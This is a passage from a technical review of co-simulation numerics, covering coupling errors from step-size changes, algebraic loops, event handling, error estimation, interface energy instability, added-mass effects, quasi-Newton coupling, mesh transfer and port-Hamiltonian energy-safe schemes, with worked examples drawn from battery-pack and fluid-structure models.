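Sampling a signal at intervals is not an error if the real system does the same. A real charging controller reads its temperature sensor at intervals, so a simulated one should too. Kyllingstad and colleagues would apply coupling-error estimates only to physical connections, such as heat flow or force, where the real interaction is continuous.

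### When a shorter step leaves a larger error

Kyllingstad (2025), in *Co-simulation errors due to step size changes*, splits a mass on a damped spring into two units. The unit containing the mass receives a force, computes the resulting motion and outputs the velocity. The unit containing the spring and damper receives that velocity, integrates it to find how far the spring has stretched, and outputs the force. Each unit therefore keeps its own record of the same position, based on the same velocity. Kyllingstad solves the equations inside each unit exactly, so any disagreement between the records is coupling error.

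During a step the force on the mass stays constant, so the velocity changes in a straight line from $v_n$ to $v_{n+1}$, and the mass moves at the average of the two. The spring unit holds the velocity at $v_n$. If $x_1$ is the position in the spring unit and $x_2$ the position in the mass unit, a step of length $H_n$ changes the gap $x_1-x_2$ by

$$\left(v_n-\frac{v_n+v_{n+1}}{2}\right)H_n=\frac{H_n}{2}\,(v_n-v_{n+1}).$$

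With a fixed step $H$, the intermediate velocities cancel when the changes are summed, leaving only the first and last. The system eventually comes to rest, so the final gap is half the initial velocity times $H$. If the mass starts at rest, the final gap is zero, because the spring unit falls behind while the mass speeds up and catches up while the mass slows down.

That cancellation depends on equal steps. If the step changes from $H_1$ to $H_2$ at a moment when the velocity is $v_K$, the final gap becomes

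$$\frac{v_0H_1}{2}+\frac{v_K(H_2-H_1)}{2}.$$

In Kyllingstad's example the mass, spring constant and damping are all 1, and the mass starts at rest with the spring stretched by 1. After two steps of length 0.1, the mass's position is 0.99 in the spring unit and 0.98 in the mass unit, and its velocity is −0.2. At about this point the program that adjusts the step length cuts it by roughly a factor of ten. The gap of 0.01 between the two positions built up over long steps, but the errors that would have cancelled it now accumulate over short ones, so almost all of it remains. The formula gives a final gap of 0.009, or 0.01 if one rounds the change in step length to −0.1. Kyllingstad's text has 0.1, apparently by mistake, since the formula and a hand calculation both give a tenth of that.

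The gap is only about 1% of the initial stretch, but it never goes away. The spring unit ends with the spring relaxed, while the mass unit ends with the mass slightly to one side. If a third unit used the mass's position to determine whether a swelling cell touched its case, the result could be wrong if the margin were small. Changing the step can also help, as when Kyllingstad started the mass with a velocity of 1 and the fixed step left the larger gap.

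Errors can also arise when the models don't store the same position twice, as Kyllingstad shows with two tanks joined by a pipe. One unit contains the first tank, the other contains the second tank and the pipe, and the flow passes between them. Each unit naturally tracks its own volume of liquid, and neither modeller would think to exchange the total. The tanks start with volumes of 0.6 and 0.4, and after one unit of time Kyllingstad adds a further volume of 1 to the first. The program uses steps of 0.001 while the flow exceeds 0.5 and steps of 0.01 otherwise. Both tanks settle near 1, but their volumes no longer add up exactly to the liquid supplied, and the discrepancy is larger than with a fixed step.

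The same error can occur wherever two units integrate the same flow. In the battery pack, the cell model and the circuit model may both integrate the current to track charge. Kyllingstad suggests limiting how sharply the step size can change, and starting with the shortest step when a run begins with rapid changes. In the spring example, sending the velocity's rate of change along with the velocity would eliminate the error. The analysis covers only held inputs and parallel exchange, and Kyllingstad expects the other schemes to reduce the effect.

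### Algebraic loops

When a charger feeds a cell through a wire, the current depends on the cell's voltage, and the cell's voltage depends on the current. Neither has to wait for the other:

$$I=\frac{V_s-V}{R_w},\qquad V=E+R_cI.$$

Here $V_s$ is the charger's voltage, $E$ the cell's voltage at zero current, and $R_w$ and $R_c$ the resistances of the wire and the cell. This is an algebraic loop, a cycle of interface variables in which each depends instantly on the next. Someone with both equations can solve them in one line of algebra, but an orchestrator that has only two black boxes must guess a current, use the cell unit to compute the voltage, use the charger unit to compute a new current from that voltage, and repeat.

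With $V_s=4.2$ volts, $E=4.0$ volts, $R_w=0.05$ ohms, $R_c=0.02$ ohms and a starting guess of zero, the next guesses for the current are 4, 2.4, 3.04 and 2.78 amperes, and they converge to the correct 2.86. Each error is $-R_c/R_w=-0.4$ times the one before. If the two resistances are swapped, the correct current is still 2.86 amperes, but the factor becomes −2.5, and the guesses of 10, −15, 47.5 and so on grow in magnitude without limit. Simple repetition works if each round shrinks the difference between successive guesses, a general rule that Gomes and colleagues derive in their tutorial.

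Some loops also pass through a unit's state, as in the repeated exchange between heat and temperature above. A shorter step helps in these loops because the temperature has less time to respond to a change in the heat. Every response in the charger's loop is immediate, so the factor doesn't depend on $H$.

Many orchestrators avoid the repetition by using the voltage from the previous exchange. This removes the loop, but the same sequence of guesses then occurs over simulated time, one per exchange. With the first pair of resistances, the current oscillates for a few steps and then settles. With the second, it grows at every exchange, and a shorter step only makes it grow sooner. Gomes and colleagues cite theory and experiments in which ignoring a loop led to prohibitively large errors.

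To find the loops, an orchestrator needs information on which outputs respond instantly to which inputs. A yes-or-no flag for each pair is enough, and suppliers can provide these flags without revealing their equations. The flags should cover individual variables rather than whole units, because a unit with several inputs and outputs can appear to be in a loop even when no variable depends on itself. Loops also matter before the first step, because the initial voltage and current must be consistent with each other.

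A physically better way to cut a loop is to use the fact that signals take time to travel. Kyllingstad and colleagues describe replacing a spring or a compressible fluid at the boundary with a short line along which waves travel at a finite speed. This makes the delay part of the model, so engineers can judge whether it is realistic. The exchange step must not exceed the delay, so the boundary must be somewhere a reasonably long delay is plausible.

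### Events between exchanges

All the error rates above assume that signals change smoothly. Suppose a shorted cell gives off 5 kilowatts until its fuse blows, 20 milliseconds into a 100-millisecond exchange step. The thermal unit keeps receiving 5 kilowatts for the remaining 80 milliseconds, which adds 400 joules that the real cell would not produce. Better extrapolation doesn't help, because nothing in the earlier values shows that the fuse is about to blow.

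Sometimes the order of events matters more than the delay. Suppose the fuse blows after 20 milliseconds and, in the simulation, a neighbouring cell's vent opens after 60. The orchestrator receives both events at the same exchange. If the blown fuse would have stopped the heating in time to keep the vent shut, the simulated vent has opened wrongly, and hot gas now flows through a model of a pack that should be cooling down. This consequence can't be predicted from the size of the timing error. Gomes and colleagues point out that, in general, when a unit's output can jump, there is no bound on how much a small delay changes the rest of the simulation.

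Locating an event exactly usually requires rollback. When the orchestrator detects that a threshold has been crossed, it restores the units to an earlier state and tries shorter steps until it has narrowed down the time of the crossing. If a unit can predict its own next event, the orchestrator can stop there without rollback, though the prediction may reveal something about the unit's contents. The receiving unit also needs a signal that a jump has occurred, because a jump and a steep slope look the same in a series of sampled values. If a value crosses a threshold and returns between two exchanges, an orchestrator that checks only the exchanged values misses the event.

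Events that happen at the same instant need a rule for their order. Some simulation tools attach a counter to the time, so that a fuse can blow and an alarm can then respond at the same clock time. In *Hybrid co-simulation*, Cremona, Lohstroh and colleagues work on extending FMI to mixtures of continuous and event-driven units. Events that crowd together are harder to handle. In an idealised model, a loose cell rattling against its case can touch it infinitely many times, at ever shorter intervals, before coming to rest. An orchestrator that stops at every contact would never reach the moment when the cell comes to rest.

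### Proving the order of execution

*Verification and synthesis of co-simulation algorithms subject to algebraic loops* (Hansen, Thule and colleagues, 2022) shows that two orchestrators can both comply with the FMI standard and still produce different results. In its example, which has two units and six operations, one orchestrator advances unit B, passes values in both directions, and then advances unit A. The other advances both units before passing any values. With an exchange step of 0.1 seconds, they produce completely different curves. Under both orchestrators, every connected pair of variables has equal values at the end of the step, so checking for that equality would not distinguish them.

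Units need different input values depending on how their programmers wrote the input handling. Some interpolate and need the value for the end of the step, while others extrapolate from the value for the start. *Generation of Co-simulation Algorithms Subject to Simulator Contracts* (Gomes, Thule and colleagues, 2020) explains that FMI 2.0 left this implicit, so an orchestrator could run a unit in a way its programmers had not intended and get incorrect results.

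Computer scientists have tried to remove the ambiguity by proof. Broman, Brooks and colleagues (2013), in *Determinate composition of FMUs for co-simulation*, worked on orchestration whose outcome does not depend on arbitrary choices. Two of them, Tripakis and Lee, summarize the aims in *Compositional System Modeling with Interfaces COSMOI* as determinism, correctness and the greatest possible progress per step. They also describe an extra function that returns the largest step a unit will accept. If it returns $h$, the unit must then accept any step up to $h$. If every unit has this function, the orchestrator can use the smallest returned value as the step, and no unit has to undo a step because another one stopped early.

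For each input, Hansen and colleagues add a contract stating whether the unit needs the value from the start or the end of the step, and a list of the outputs that respond instantly to that input. They then translate the orchestrator into a model for UPPAAL, a model checker that explores every state a system can reach. The checker tracks the time each value belongs to. For example, it rejects an orchestrator that reads an output before setting the inputs it depends on. The same tool can generate a correct orchestrator for a given set of units, including cases with algebraic loops and units that reject a step. They connected it to a working co-simulation engine and used it on two real-world cases.

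This is full formal verification, and it rules out a class of mistakes that engineers would struggle to diagnose from the simulation's output. But the theorem covers only the order of operations. The checker doesn't examine what the units compute, and Hansen and colleagues state that their techniques "cannot account for the numerical aspect" of a co-simulation. A verified orchestrator can therefore still run the battery pack with an exchange step far too long for its fuses. The result also depends on the contracts being correct. If a supplier declares the wrong kind of input for a unit, the proof doesn't cover the unit that is actually simulated.

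### Estimating the error during a run

Modelers still have to check whether the step is short enough. The ideal check would be a comparison with a monolithic simulation of the same equations, but if one were available, there would be little need for the co-simulation. Error estimators therefore rely on signs of error in the values that the units exchange.

Step doubling (Richardson extrapolation) estimates the error by comparing the result of one long step with that of two steps half as long. If one step of length $H$ makes an error of about $cH^2$, the two half steps together make an error of about $\tfrac{1}{2}cH^2$, so the difference between the results is roughly the error in the two-step result. Both calculations must start from the same state, which requires rollback or a second co-simulation running alongside, and this adds considerably to the computing time.

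Kyllingstad and colleagues review three methods that need neither. The simplest compares the input a unit has been using with the fresh value at the next exchange. The second, a predictor-corrector method, fits a polynomial through earlier outputs and compares its prediction with the new output. For held inputs and equal steps, the estimated error is

$$y_n-2y_{n-1}+y_{n-2}.$$

The third method uses pairs of variables whose product is power. Suppose the circuit and the cell last exchanged 3.60 volts and 100 amperes, and the new values are 3.50 volts and 110 amperes. The cell unit has been using the old current, so the power on its side is 3.50 × 100 = 350 watts. The circuit unit has been using the old voltage, so the power on its side is 3.60 × 110 = 396 watts. The difference of 46 watts, the power residual, comes from the coupling alone. If inputs are held constant between exchanges, the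 energy error over the step is about half the residual times the step length $H$, or 2.3 joules for a step of a tenth of a second. Kyllingstad, Sadjina and Skjong, who developed this method themselves, stress that the power residual at the exchange is exact but the energy figure is an approximation.

| Estimator | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Step doubling | rollback or a second co-simulation | changes too fast for either step length |
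| Old input against new input | interface values only | outputs that respond instantly to inputs, unless corrected for |
| Predictor against new output | the kind of extrapolation inside the units | long steps |
| Energy residual | paired variables, ideally with power as their product | errors that leave the two powers equal |

The residual at an interface can be zero even when both units are using out-of-date inputs. For example, if voltage and current both rise by 5% between exchanges, each unit multiplies one old value by one new value, and both get the same power. Adding up the residuals of several interfaces can also hide errors, since energy gained at one may offset energy lost at another.

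Fast oscillations can make all of these methods fail. If a vibration completes a whole number of cycles between exchanges, the sampled values don't change, and an estimator that compares them detects no error. Kyllingstad and colleagues warn that most estimators become less reliable as errors grow. They suggest running the same simulation with several step lengths. The estimated error should rise with step length, and if it starts to fall beyond some length, that length is too long to trust.

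Combining the error estimates into one number makes the result depend on the units of measurement again. In the spring example, the force runs to hundreds of newtons and the velocity to a few metres per second, so a tiny error in the force outweighs a serious one in the velocity. The usual remedy is to divide each error by a tolerance, but choosing tolerances takes some knowledge of the system and often trial and error. A large estimate at one interface may also have its cause at another.

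With a combined figure $\epsilon$, scaled so that 1 is just acceptable, a program can adjust the step as it goes:

$$H_{\text{new}}=\epsilon^{-1/p}\,H_{\text{old}},$$

where $p$ is the power of $H$ with which the estimate grows. If $p=2$ and the error is four times too large, the next step is half as long. This rule tends to oscillate, so Kyllingstad and colleagues recommend a gentler version that also takes the previous error into account, with limits on the step and on how fast it can change. They tried it on a standard test problem, a 400 kg quarter of a car on its suspension and wheel, and set the tolerance so that the run took about 4,000 steps, as many as with a fixed step of a millisecond. The adaptive version spent more of those steps on the violent first part of the motion and was more accurate for the same amount of computing.

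Without rollback, though, the program can only shorten the next step, and the error that prompted the change stays in the results. In Kyllingstad's spring example, a controller of this kind, using an energy estimate, shortened the step in a way that preserved the gap between the two positions. The gap had built up over several steps, but each estimate covers only one. Mathematicians have shown that, under certain conditions, the total error stays bounded in terms of the errors in single steps, but these conditions are hard to confirm for units whose equations are secret. A formal guarantee needs an upper limit on the error, and these methods supply only an estimate.

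In practice, engineers often settle for rerunning the simulation with a different step. *An efficient co-simulation and control approach to tackle complex multi-domain energetic systems* (Vallée, Bavière and colleagues, 2019) describes PEGASE, an energy-system simulation platform that never repeats an exchange. Its developers say that a reasonable user will check that the results don't depend on the step. In a simulation of a solar power plant that boils water directly in its collector tubes, two models exchange temperature and heat flow at the tube surface every two seconds, and the developers saw no numerical instability.

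Such a check covers only the situations simulated in the runs, so Vallée and colleagues go too far when they write that it guarantees that the inaccuracy of this kind of coupling plays no part. Engineers might find that an interval of two seconds is short enough when a cloud passes, but they still wouldn't know whether it is short enough when a pipe bursts.

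## Instability and false energy at the interface

An ideal mass on a frictionless spring keeps its energy forever, so any growth or decay in a simulation of one is an error. Suppose one unit contains a mass of 1 kg and another a spring with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre, and each solves its own equations exactly. The spring unit outputs a force equal to minus its stretch $x$, and the mass unit outputs its velocity $v$. If they exchange values in parallel and hold them for a step of $H$ seconds, each step gives

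$$x_{n+1}=x_n+Hv_n,\qquad v_{n+1}=v_n-Hx_n.$$

The energy is $E=\tfrac12(x^2+v^2)$. Squaring both equations and adding them makes the mixed terms cancel, which leaves

$$E_{n+1}=(1+H^2)\,E_n.$$

With $H=0.1$, the energy grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps, or ten seconds, it has grown by a factor of 2.7, while the mass has completed only about one and a half oscillations. With a step of 0.01, the energy grows by about 10% in ten seconds, but it still doubles every 70 seconds.

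### Where the extra energy comes from

Neither unit creates energy on its own. During the step the spring unit uses the old velocity, so by its figures it ends the step giving out a power of $-x_{n+1}v_n$. The mass unit uses the old force, so by its figures it receives $-x_nv_{n+1}$. The power received exceeds the power given out by

$$-x_nv_{n+1}+x_{n+1}v_n=H\,(x_n^2+v_n^2).$$

This is the power residual that served as an error estimate in the previous section. In *Energy Conservation and Power Bonds in Co-Simulations*, Sadjina, Skjong and colleagues (2016) show that it adds directly to the energy of the coupled system, and they call balanced energy flows a prerequisite for stability. The energy gained, $H^2E_n$, is half the residual times the step size $H$. Their formula omits the factor of one half, so it would give twice the true gain here. Errors from speeding up and slowing down partly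 cancelled in Kyllingstad's damped spring, but they do not cancel here because the residual is positive whatever the mass is doing.

Friction can hide the problem. A friction force of $c$ times the mass's velocity removes a fraction of about $cH$ of the energy per step, while the exchange adds a fraction $H^2$. The motion dies away only if $H$ is less than about $c$. An engineer could therefore find a step that works for a well-damped version of a model, then reduce the damping and get a growing oscillation at the same step.

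Changing the order of execution removes the growth without shortening the step. If the mass unit advances first and the spring unit then receives the mass's new velocity, the quantity $x^2+v^2-Hxv$ stays constant. For any $H$ below 2, this keeps $x$ and $v$ within fixed limits. With $H=0.1$ and a mass released from rest, the energy stays within about 5% of its correct value however long the simulation runs.

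The result can still be wrong. With $H=1$, the simulated energy stays within its limits, but the simulated mass repeats its motion every 6 seconds, while the real one takes 6.28 seconds. After about 67 seconds, the two are on opposite sides of the midpoint.

### A light structure in a dense fluid

Anything that accelerates in water has to accelerate some of the water too. The effect is like extra mass, which engineers call added mass. If a structure has mass $m_s$, the fluid adds $m_a$, and an outside force $F$ acts on the structure, its acceleration $a$ satisfies $m_sa=F-m_aa$. In a co-simulation, the fluid unit computes its resistance from the last acceleration it received, and the structure unit then computes a new one:

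$$m_s\,a_{k+1}=F-m_a\,a_k.$$

Subtracting the exact equation shows what happens to the error $\varepsilon$ in the acceleration:

$$\varepsilon_{k+1}=-r\,\varepsilon_k,\qquad r=\frac{m_a}{m_s}.$$

With $r=1.5$, ten exchanges multiply the error by 58. If the structure has a mass of 1 kg and the force is 2.5 newtons, the correct acceleration is 1 metre per second squared, but a first guess of zero leads to 2.5, then −1.25, then 4.4. *A Multi-Vector Interface Quasi-Newton Method with Linear Complexity for Partitioned Fluid-Structure Interaction* (2020) describes the same mechanism in full fluid simulations, where too large a deformation causes too large a fluid acceleration, which causes too large a force back on the structure.

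The time step does not appear in the formula. An incompressible fluid transmits pressure instantly, so the coupling forms an algebraic loop, like the one between the charger and the cell. The loop settles only if $r$ is below one, a condition that the small-gain theorem generalises. *Fluid-structure interaction modelling and stabilisation of a patient-specific arteriovenous access fistula* (2017), which simulates a surgical connection between an artery and a vein, reports that the instability gets worse as the time step shrinks.

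The standard analysis is by Causin, Gerbeau and Nobile, in *Added-mass effect in the design of partitioned algorithms for fluid-structure problems*. They simplified an artery to a thin elastic wall along a channel of frictionless fluid. A real wall can bend in many shapes, each with its own added mass. The largest, per unit area of wall, is the fluid's density times

$$\mu=\frac{L}{\pi\tanh(\pi R/L)},$$

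where $L$ is the length of the channel and $R$ its radius. They proved that a standard scheme with one exchange per step is unstable for every step length if the wall's mass per unit area is below this value. For blood in a channel of radius 1 cm and length 6 cm, the threshold is 3.98 grams per square centimetre. In their tests, runs with steps of a ten-thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of a second became unstable very close to it.

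The threshold rises from 0.7 grams per square centimetre for a 2 cm channel to 10.5 for a 10 cm one. A simulation of a short test section might therefore run well while a longer version of the same model fails. Real arteries are far too light for the scheme. Causin and colleagues list 1.1 grams per square centimetre for a wall a millimetre thick, which looks about ten times too high, since tissue is about as dense as water.

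The same formula gives a rough estimate for a liquid-cooled battery pack. An aluminium plate 10 cm long and 1 mm thick has a mass of 2.7 kg per square metre, and deep water on one side adds about 32 kg per square metre, so $r$ is about 12. Air adds about 0.04 kg per square metre, so $r$ is about 0.014 and each exchange divides the error by about 70. This contrast helps explain why loose coupling works well for aircraft structures in air but fails for arteries, as Causin and colleagues reported. Validating a coupling method on air-cooled packs would therefore show little about how it behaves with liquid.

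A structure heavier than its added mass can also become unstable if it is stiff enough, but in that case a shorter step helps.

A similar loop arises when a cell unit sends its wall temperature to a coolant unit, which returns the heat flow. In a steady state, each round multiplies the error by $-R_s/R_f$, where $R_s$ is the thermal resistance of the cell and $R_f$ that of the coolant. Resistances of 0.3 and 0.2 degrees per watt give a factor of −1.5, as in the fluid example. Ansys' *Quasi-Newton Stabilization Algorithm*, a help page for its coupling software, warns of stability problems when the side that sends the heat flow, here the coolant, has a resistance similar to or smaller than the other side's, for example when the fluid layer is thin. Better cooling therefore makes the simulation harder to stabilise. If the wall stores heat, however, a shorter time step does help.

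### Relaxation and quasi-Newton coupling

Causin and colleagues show that solving fluid and structure jointly is stable for any step length. Repeating the exchange until the values agree would give that joint solution, but for a light structure the plain repetition diverges just as single exchanges do. The usual remedy, under-relaxation, moves only a fraction $\omega$ of the way from the old value to the new one. The error then changes by a factor of $1-\omega(1+r)$ each round, so the repetition converges if

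$$0<\omega<\frac{2}{1+r}.$$

For $r=1.5$ the limit is 0.8, and $\omega=0.4$ gives the correct answer in one round. But in real structures $r$ varies between bending shapes, from nearly zero up to its maximum, and one $\omega$ has to work for all of them. For the cooling plate, where $r$ reaches 12, the best compromise is $\omega=1/7$. Each round then leaves six-sevenths of the worst error, so a tenfold reduction takes about 15 rounds.

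If the roles are reversed, so that the structure unit sends a force and the fluid unit returns the motion, the error factor becomes $-1/r$, which shrinks the error when $r$ is large. But fine ripples in the wall have very little added mass, so $1/r$ is very large for them. The single-mass calculation does not show this problem because it leaves out the ripples. Causin and colleagues found that the largest usable $\omega$ fell from 0.046 to 0.022 to 0.0135 as they divided the wall into 20, 40 and 60 elements, and they judged the method impractical.

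Quasi-Newton coupling uses the history of the rounds to find a better correction. Newton's method would find the matching values quickly if it knew how the mismatch responds to each interface variable, but black-box units do not provide these slopes. The quasi-Newton method estimates them from earlier rounds. Let $x_k$ be the guess in round $k$, $\tilde{x}_k$ the value that comes back from the units, and $d_k=\tilde{x}_k-x_k$ the mismatch. The program collects the changes in $d$ between rounds as the columns of a matrix $V$, and the changes in $\tilde{x}$ as the columns of $W$. It then looks for the mixture $c$ of past changes that comes closest to cancelling the current mismatch, and applies the same mixture to the returned values:

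$$Vc\approx-d_k,\qquad x_{k+1}=\tilde{x}_k+Wc.$$

In the example with $r=1.5$, a guess of 0 returns 2.5, a mismatch of 2.5. Moving the guess a tenth of the way toward the returned value gives 0.25, which returns 2.125, a mismatch of 1.875. The mismatch has fallen by 0.625, so removing the rest takes three more steps of the same size. The first step lowered the returned value by 0.375, so three more lower it to $2.125-1.125=1$, which is the correct acceleration, found without using either mass.

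An interface with thousands of values needs more rounds. The recommended settings for preCICE, an open-source library for joining simulation programs, keep up to 100 past rounds for large simulations, reuse those from 10 to 30 earlier time steps, and filter out changes that nearly duplicate one another. They also have each unit solve its own equations to a tolerance 100 times stricter than the coupling's. According to *A waveform iteration implementation for black-box multi-rate higher-order coupling* (2025), programs that use preCICE communicate directly, without a central orchestrator. *A time adaptive multirate Quasi-Newton waveform iteration for coupled problems* (2025) extends the method to units that choose their own, different time steps.

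In *Partitioned Co-Simulation for CAD-integrated Vibroacoustic Problems in Unbounded Domains*, Camarotti, Le and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on a steel plate 1 metre long and 1 cm thick vibrating in water. Plain repetition failed, and two versions of Aitken relaxation, which adjusts $\omega$ after every round, broke down, one above about 191 hertz and the other above about 427 hertz. Quasi-Newton coupling converged at every frequency they tried, and over most of the range its sound pressure differed from a monolithic solution by less than 0.25%.

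The model used by Camarotti and colleagues stores the size and phase of a vibration together as a complex number. When they applied quasi-Newton corrections to the real and imaginary parts separately, the program still returned a finite pressure at every frequency. But it often stopped at the limit of 50 rounds without converging, and at high frequencies the pressures were badly wrong. This failure is more worrying than a breakdown because someone who looked only at the output, and not at the convergence record, could have mistaken the pressures for valid results.

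Other methods avoid repetition by changing what crosses the interface. *On the stability of a loosely-coupled scheme* (2019) studies passing the fluid a combination of force and velocity instead of just one of them, and derives a stability condition that involves the time step, the weighting of the two quantities and the added mass. *A stable partitioned FSI algorithm for incompressible flow and structural shells* (2013) presents a scheme that accounts for added mass directly and is stable with a single exchange. However, *Insights into the performance of loosely-coupled FSI schemes* (2021) finds that one such scheme adds artificial damping and, with a heavy weighting, substantially changes the structure's natural frequency, so a stable simulation can still misrepresent how the structure vibrates.

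### Transfer between unlike meshes

Most programs for fluids and solids divide space into a mesh of small cells. Two coupled programs rarely divide their shared surface in the same way, so values have to be converted from one mesh to the other. Ideally the conversion would preserve both the local values and the total, but simple methods often preserve only one.

Suppose the fluid mesh divides a surface of one square metre into three equal strips, and the structure mesh divides it into two halves. A uniform pressure of 300 pascals puts 100 newtons on each strip. If the program assigns each strip's force to the nearest half, the middle strip's force has to go to one half, though the strip is equally near to both. One half then gets 200 newtons and the other gets 100. The total force is right, but the uniform pressure has become 400 pascals on one half and 200 on the other.

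Copying pressures instead of forces works perfectly in that case but fails when the strips have pressures of 150, 600 and 150 pascals. The total force is again 300 newtons, but each half copies the pressure of the nearest strip, an outer one, so the pressure on the structure is 150 pascals everywhere and half the load is lost. Dividing each strip's force between the halves in proportion to their overlap with it preserves the total in both cases, but the peak of 600 pascals still becomes a uniform 300.

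*A Consistent Interface Reconstruction and Coupling Method for Multiphysics Simulations* (Huff and Poovathingal, 2026) presents a method for joining a smooth surface, on which a fluid program computes heat or pressure, to a solid made of small squares. The method divides the load on each piece of the surface among the squares it overlaps, according to the amount of overlap. The total load is exact by construction if every piece overlaps at least one square. Huff and Poovathingal applied a smoothly varying flux to five shapes and compared the values that reached the squares with the correct ones. The average local error was below 2.5% for all five shapes and at most about 1% for the square, the diamond and the near-circle. The abstract's figure of below 1% fits only those three.

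Most of the error seems to come from reconstructing the surface, especially at corners and slanted edges. Huff and Poovathingal also simulated a surface wearing away at a constant rate. The square and the diamond disappeared 6.8% and 7.8% too early, although at most 0.6% of their original volume should have remained by then. They disappeared early because material at the corners was losing volume from two sides at once. All of these tests were two-dimensional.

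Motion must also cross the interface, and if its transfer doesn't match the transfer of load, the interface does false work. In the earlier example, with forces of 50, 200 and 50 newtons on the strips, suppose the left half of the structure moves 1 mm in the direction of the load while the right half stays still. On the fluid mesh, the left strip moves 1 mm and the middle strip 0.5 mm, so the fluid does 0.15 joules of work. With copied pressures, the force on the left half of the structure is 75 newtons, so the structure receives 0.075 joules. In a vibration, the load usually differs between the outward and return strokes, so these discrepancies need not cancel, and the transfer alone can add energy to the motion or damp it.

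A simple rule prevents this. If a matrix $M$ converts the structure's displacements $u_s$ to the fluid mesh, its transpose should convert the fluid's forces $F_f$ back:

$$u_f=Mu_s,\quad F_s=M^{\mathsf T}F_f\quad\Longrightarrow\quad F_s^{\mathsf T}u_s=F_f^{\mathsf T}u_f.$$

In the example, this gives the left half 150 newtons and the correct work of 0.15 joules. Preserving work removes one source of error, but the transferred values can still be inaccurate. Camarotti and colleagues use the rule and find errors that depend on how they build $M$. With a very coarse sound mesh, copying from the nearest point caused larger errors near resonances than interpolating within the nearest element. With a finer mesh, interpolation stayed within 1% of the monolithic solution at every frequency.

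### Passive units

A unit is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has stored or received. If $E$ is the stored energy and the interface variables are an effort $e$ and a flow $f$, with flow into the unit positive, passivity means

$$\dot{E}\le ef.$$

If two passive units share the same effort and the flow out of one equals the flow into the other, then $e_A=e_B$ and $f_A+f_B=0$. Their powers therefore sum to zero, and the total stored energy cannot rise. Few properties of parts carry over to the whole this easily. This holds whatever the units contain, so a supplier could in principle guarantee passivity without revealing any equations.

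The port-Hamiltonian form is a way of writing a unit's equations that makes passivity visible:

$$\dot{x}=(J-R)\,\nabla E(x)+Ge,\qquad f=G^{\mathsf T}\nabla E(x).$$

The matrix $J$ moves energy around inside the unit. It is skew-symmetric ($J^{\mathsf T}=-J$), so it does not change the total energy. $R$ represents friction and other losses, and $G$ connects the unit to its surroundings. The rate of change of $E$ is $ef$ minus a loss that is never negative. *Structure-Preserving Coupling and Decoupling of Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (Ehrhardt, Günther and Ševčovič, 2025) shows that joining units of this form with a skew-symmetric coupling produces a larger system of the same form.

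These results apply to continuous equations, in which both units have the same effort and flow at every moment. The mass and the spring at the start of this section are both passive, with $R=0$, and each unit solved its equations exactly. The simulation still gained energy because holding values from the last exchange kept the two powers from cancelling. Certifying that every unit is passive therefore does not rule out false energy unless the exchange also preserves power.

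Modellers can calculate thermal power by multiplying temperature by entropy flow, but engineers' existing thermal units generally exchange heat flow instead.

### An energy guarantee for an unfinished iteration

Repeating the exchange until the values agree brings the two powers back into balance, but a simulation that must keep up with a real machine may have to stop before then. Wei, Tao and colleagues (2026) designed an exchange that keeps an energy guarantee even when it stops early (*Early-Terminable Energy-Safe Iterative Coupling for Parallel Simulation of Partitioned Port-Hamiltonian Systems*).

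They begin by replacing effort and flow with two wave variables, one entering the unit and one leaving it:

$$w^{\text{in}}=\frac{e+\gamma f}{\sqrt{2\gamma}},\qquad w^{\text{out}}=\frac{e-\gamma f}{\sqrt{2\gamma}}.$$

The positive number $\gamma$ sets the weight of flow against effort. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$ef=\tfrac12\left[(w^{\text{in}})^2-(w^{\text{out}})^2\right],$$

so the power entering the unit is the power of the incoming wave minus that of the outgoing one. Joining two units also becomes simple, because each unit's outgoing wave is the other's incoming wave. Swapping two numbers doesn't change the sum of their squares, so the connection itself cannot create energy.

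At each exchange step, the program looks for incoming waves $u$ that are consistent with this swap. It starts by swapping the outgoing waves from the previous step and then repeats three operations:

1. Both units try out the step with the incoming waves $u$, in parallel. The program records their outgoing waves $b$ and discards the resulting states.
2. It computes a correction towards a consistent connection, $c=\tfrac13(2z+Pz)$, where $z=2b-u$ and $P$ swaps the two waves.
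3. It replaces $u$ with $u+c-b$.

When $c=b$, the guess stops changing and each incoming wave equals the other unit's outgoing wave. The procedure is a form of Douglas–Rachford splitting, a general method for satisfying two requirements by handling them alternately. Under the conditions below, no round moves $u$ farther from the solution. After a chosen number of rounds $K$, the program swaps the latest outgoing waves and uses them to advance the actual states of both units.

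For any $K$, including zero, Wei and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta E+\tfrac12\left(|u_K-u^*|^2-|u_0-u^*|^2\right)\le\tfrac12\left(|w^{\text{in}}|^2-|w^{\text{out}}|^2\right).$$

Here $\Delta E$ is the change in the energy stored in both units, and $u^*$ is the solution the rounds are approaching. The waves on the right-hand side come from the final, real step and are scaled so that their squares are energies.

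The proof requires first that each unit's solver be passive from step to step. Some methods guarantee this by construction, such as the implicit midpoint rule for linear systems. Second, each unit's outgoing wave must respond to its incoming wave without amplifying or reversing it. For ordinary springs, masses and dampers, the second condition holds locally if $\gamma$ is no larger than the unit's smallest impedance, the change in effort per unit change in flow. A supplier would have to disclose that value, because finding it requires linearising the unit's equations. The trial steps also require something equivalent to rollback.

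The inequality does not rule out a rise in stored energy, because its right-hand side can be positive if the rounds stop early. The bracket on the left is never positive, so the inequality would be stronger without it, and that stronger version follows from the solvers' passivity alone. The results are firmer at the two extremes. With full agreement, the right-hand side is zero and energy cannot rise in any step. With no rounds at all, the incoming waves are the previous outgoing ones, as with the short delay line described earlier, and the stored energy plus the energy of the waves in transit cannot grow over the whole run. For a few rounds, Wei and colleagues state that their augmented energy "does not chain across steps", so the theorem does not limit how much energy could build up over thousands of steps.

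They tested the method on two joined oscillators of 8 and 4 kg, one with a spring that stiffens as it stretches, over 10 seconds in steps of 0.01 seconds. With 0 to 50 rounds per step, any violation of the inequality was around $10^{-14}$, the size of rounding errors, which is good evidence that the program implements the mathematics correctly. They checked the condition on the waves by randomly sampling 32 pairs at each step, which supports the condition for this run but doesn't prove it.

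The error in the positions, relative to a monolithic solution, was largest with no rounds and fell as the number of rounds rose, even though the energy inequality held throughout. Wei and colleagues do not yet have a formula for the size of this error after a given number of rounds. They prove that it approaches zero as the number of rounds increases without limit, but the monolithic simulation used for comparison has the same time step and has errors of its own.

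The proof also covers only linear, lossless connections, such as rigid joints, ideal gears and ideal transformers. It does not cover gears whose ratio depends on position or surfaces that come into and out of contact, except in special cases where the connection can stay fixed during each step. One example of such contact is a battery cell that swells and meets its case partway through a charge.

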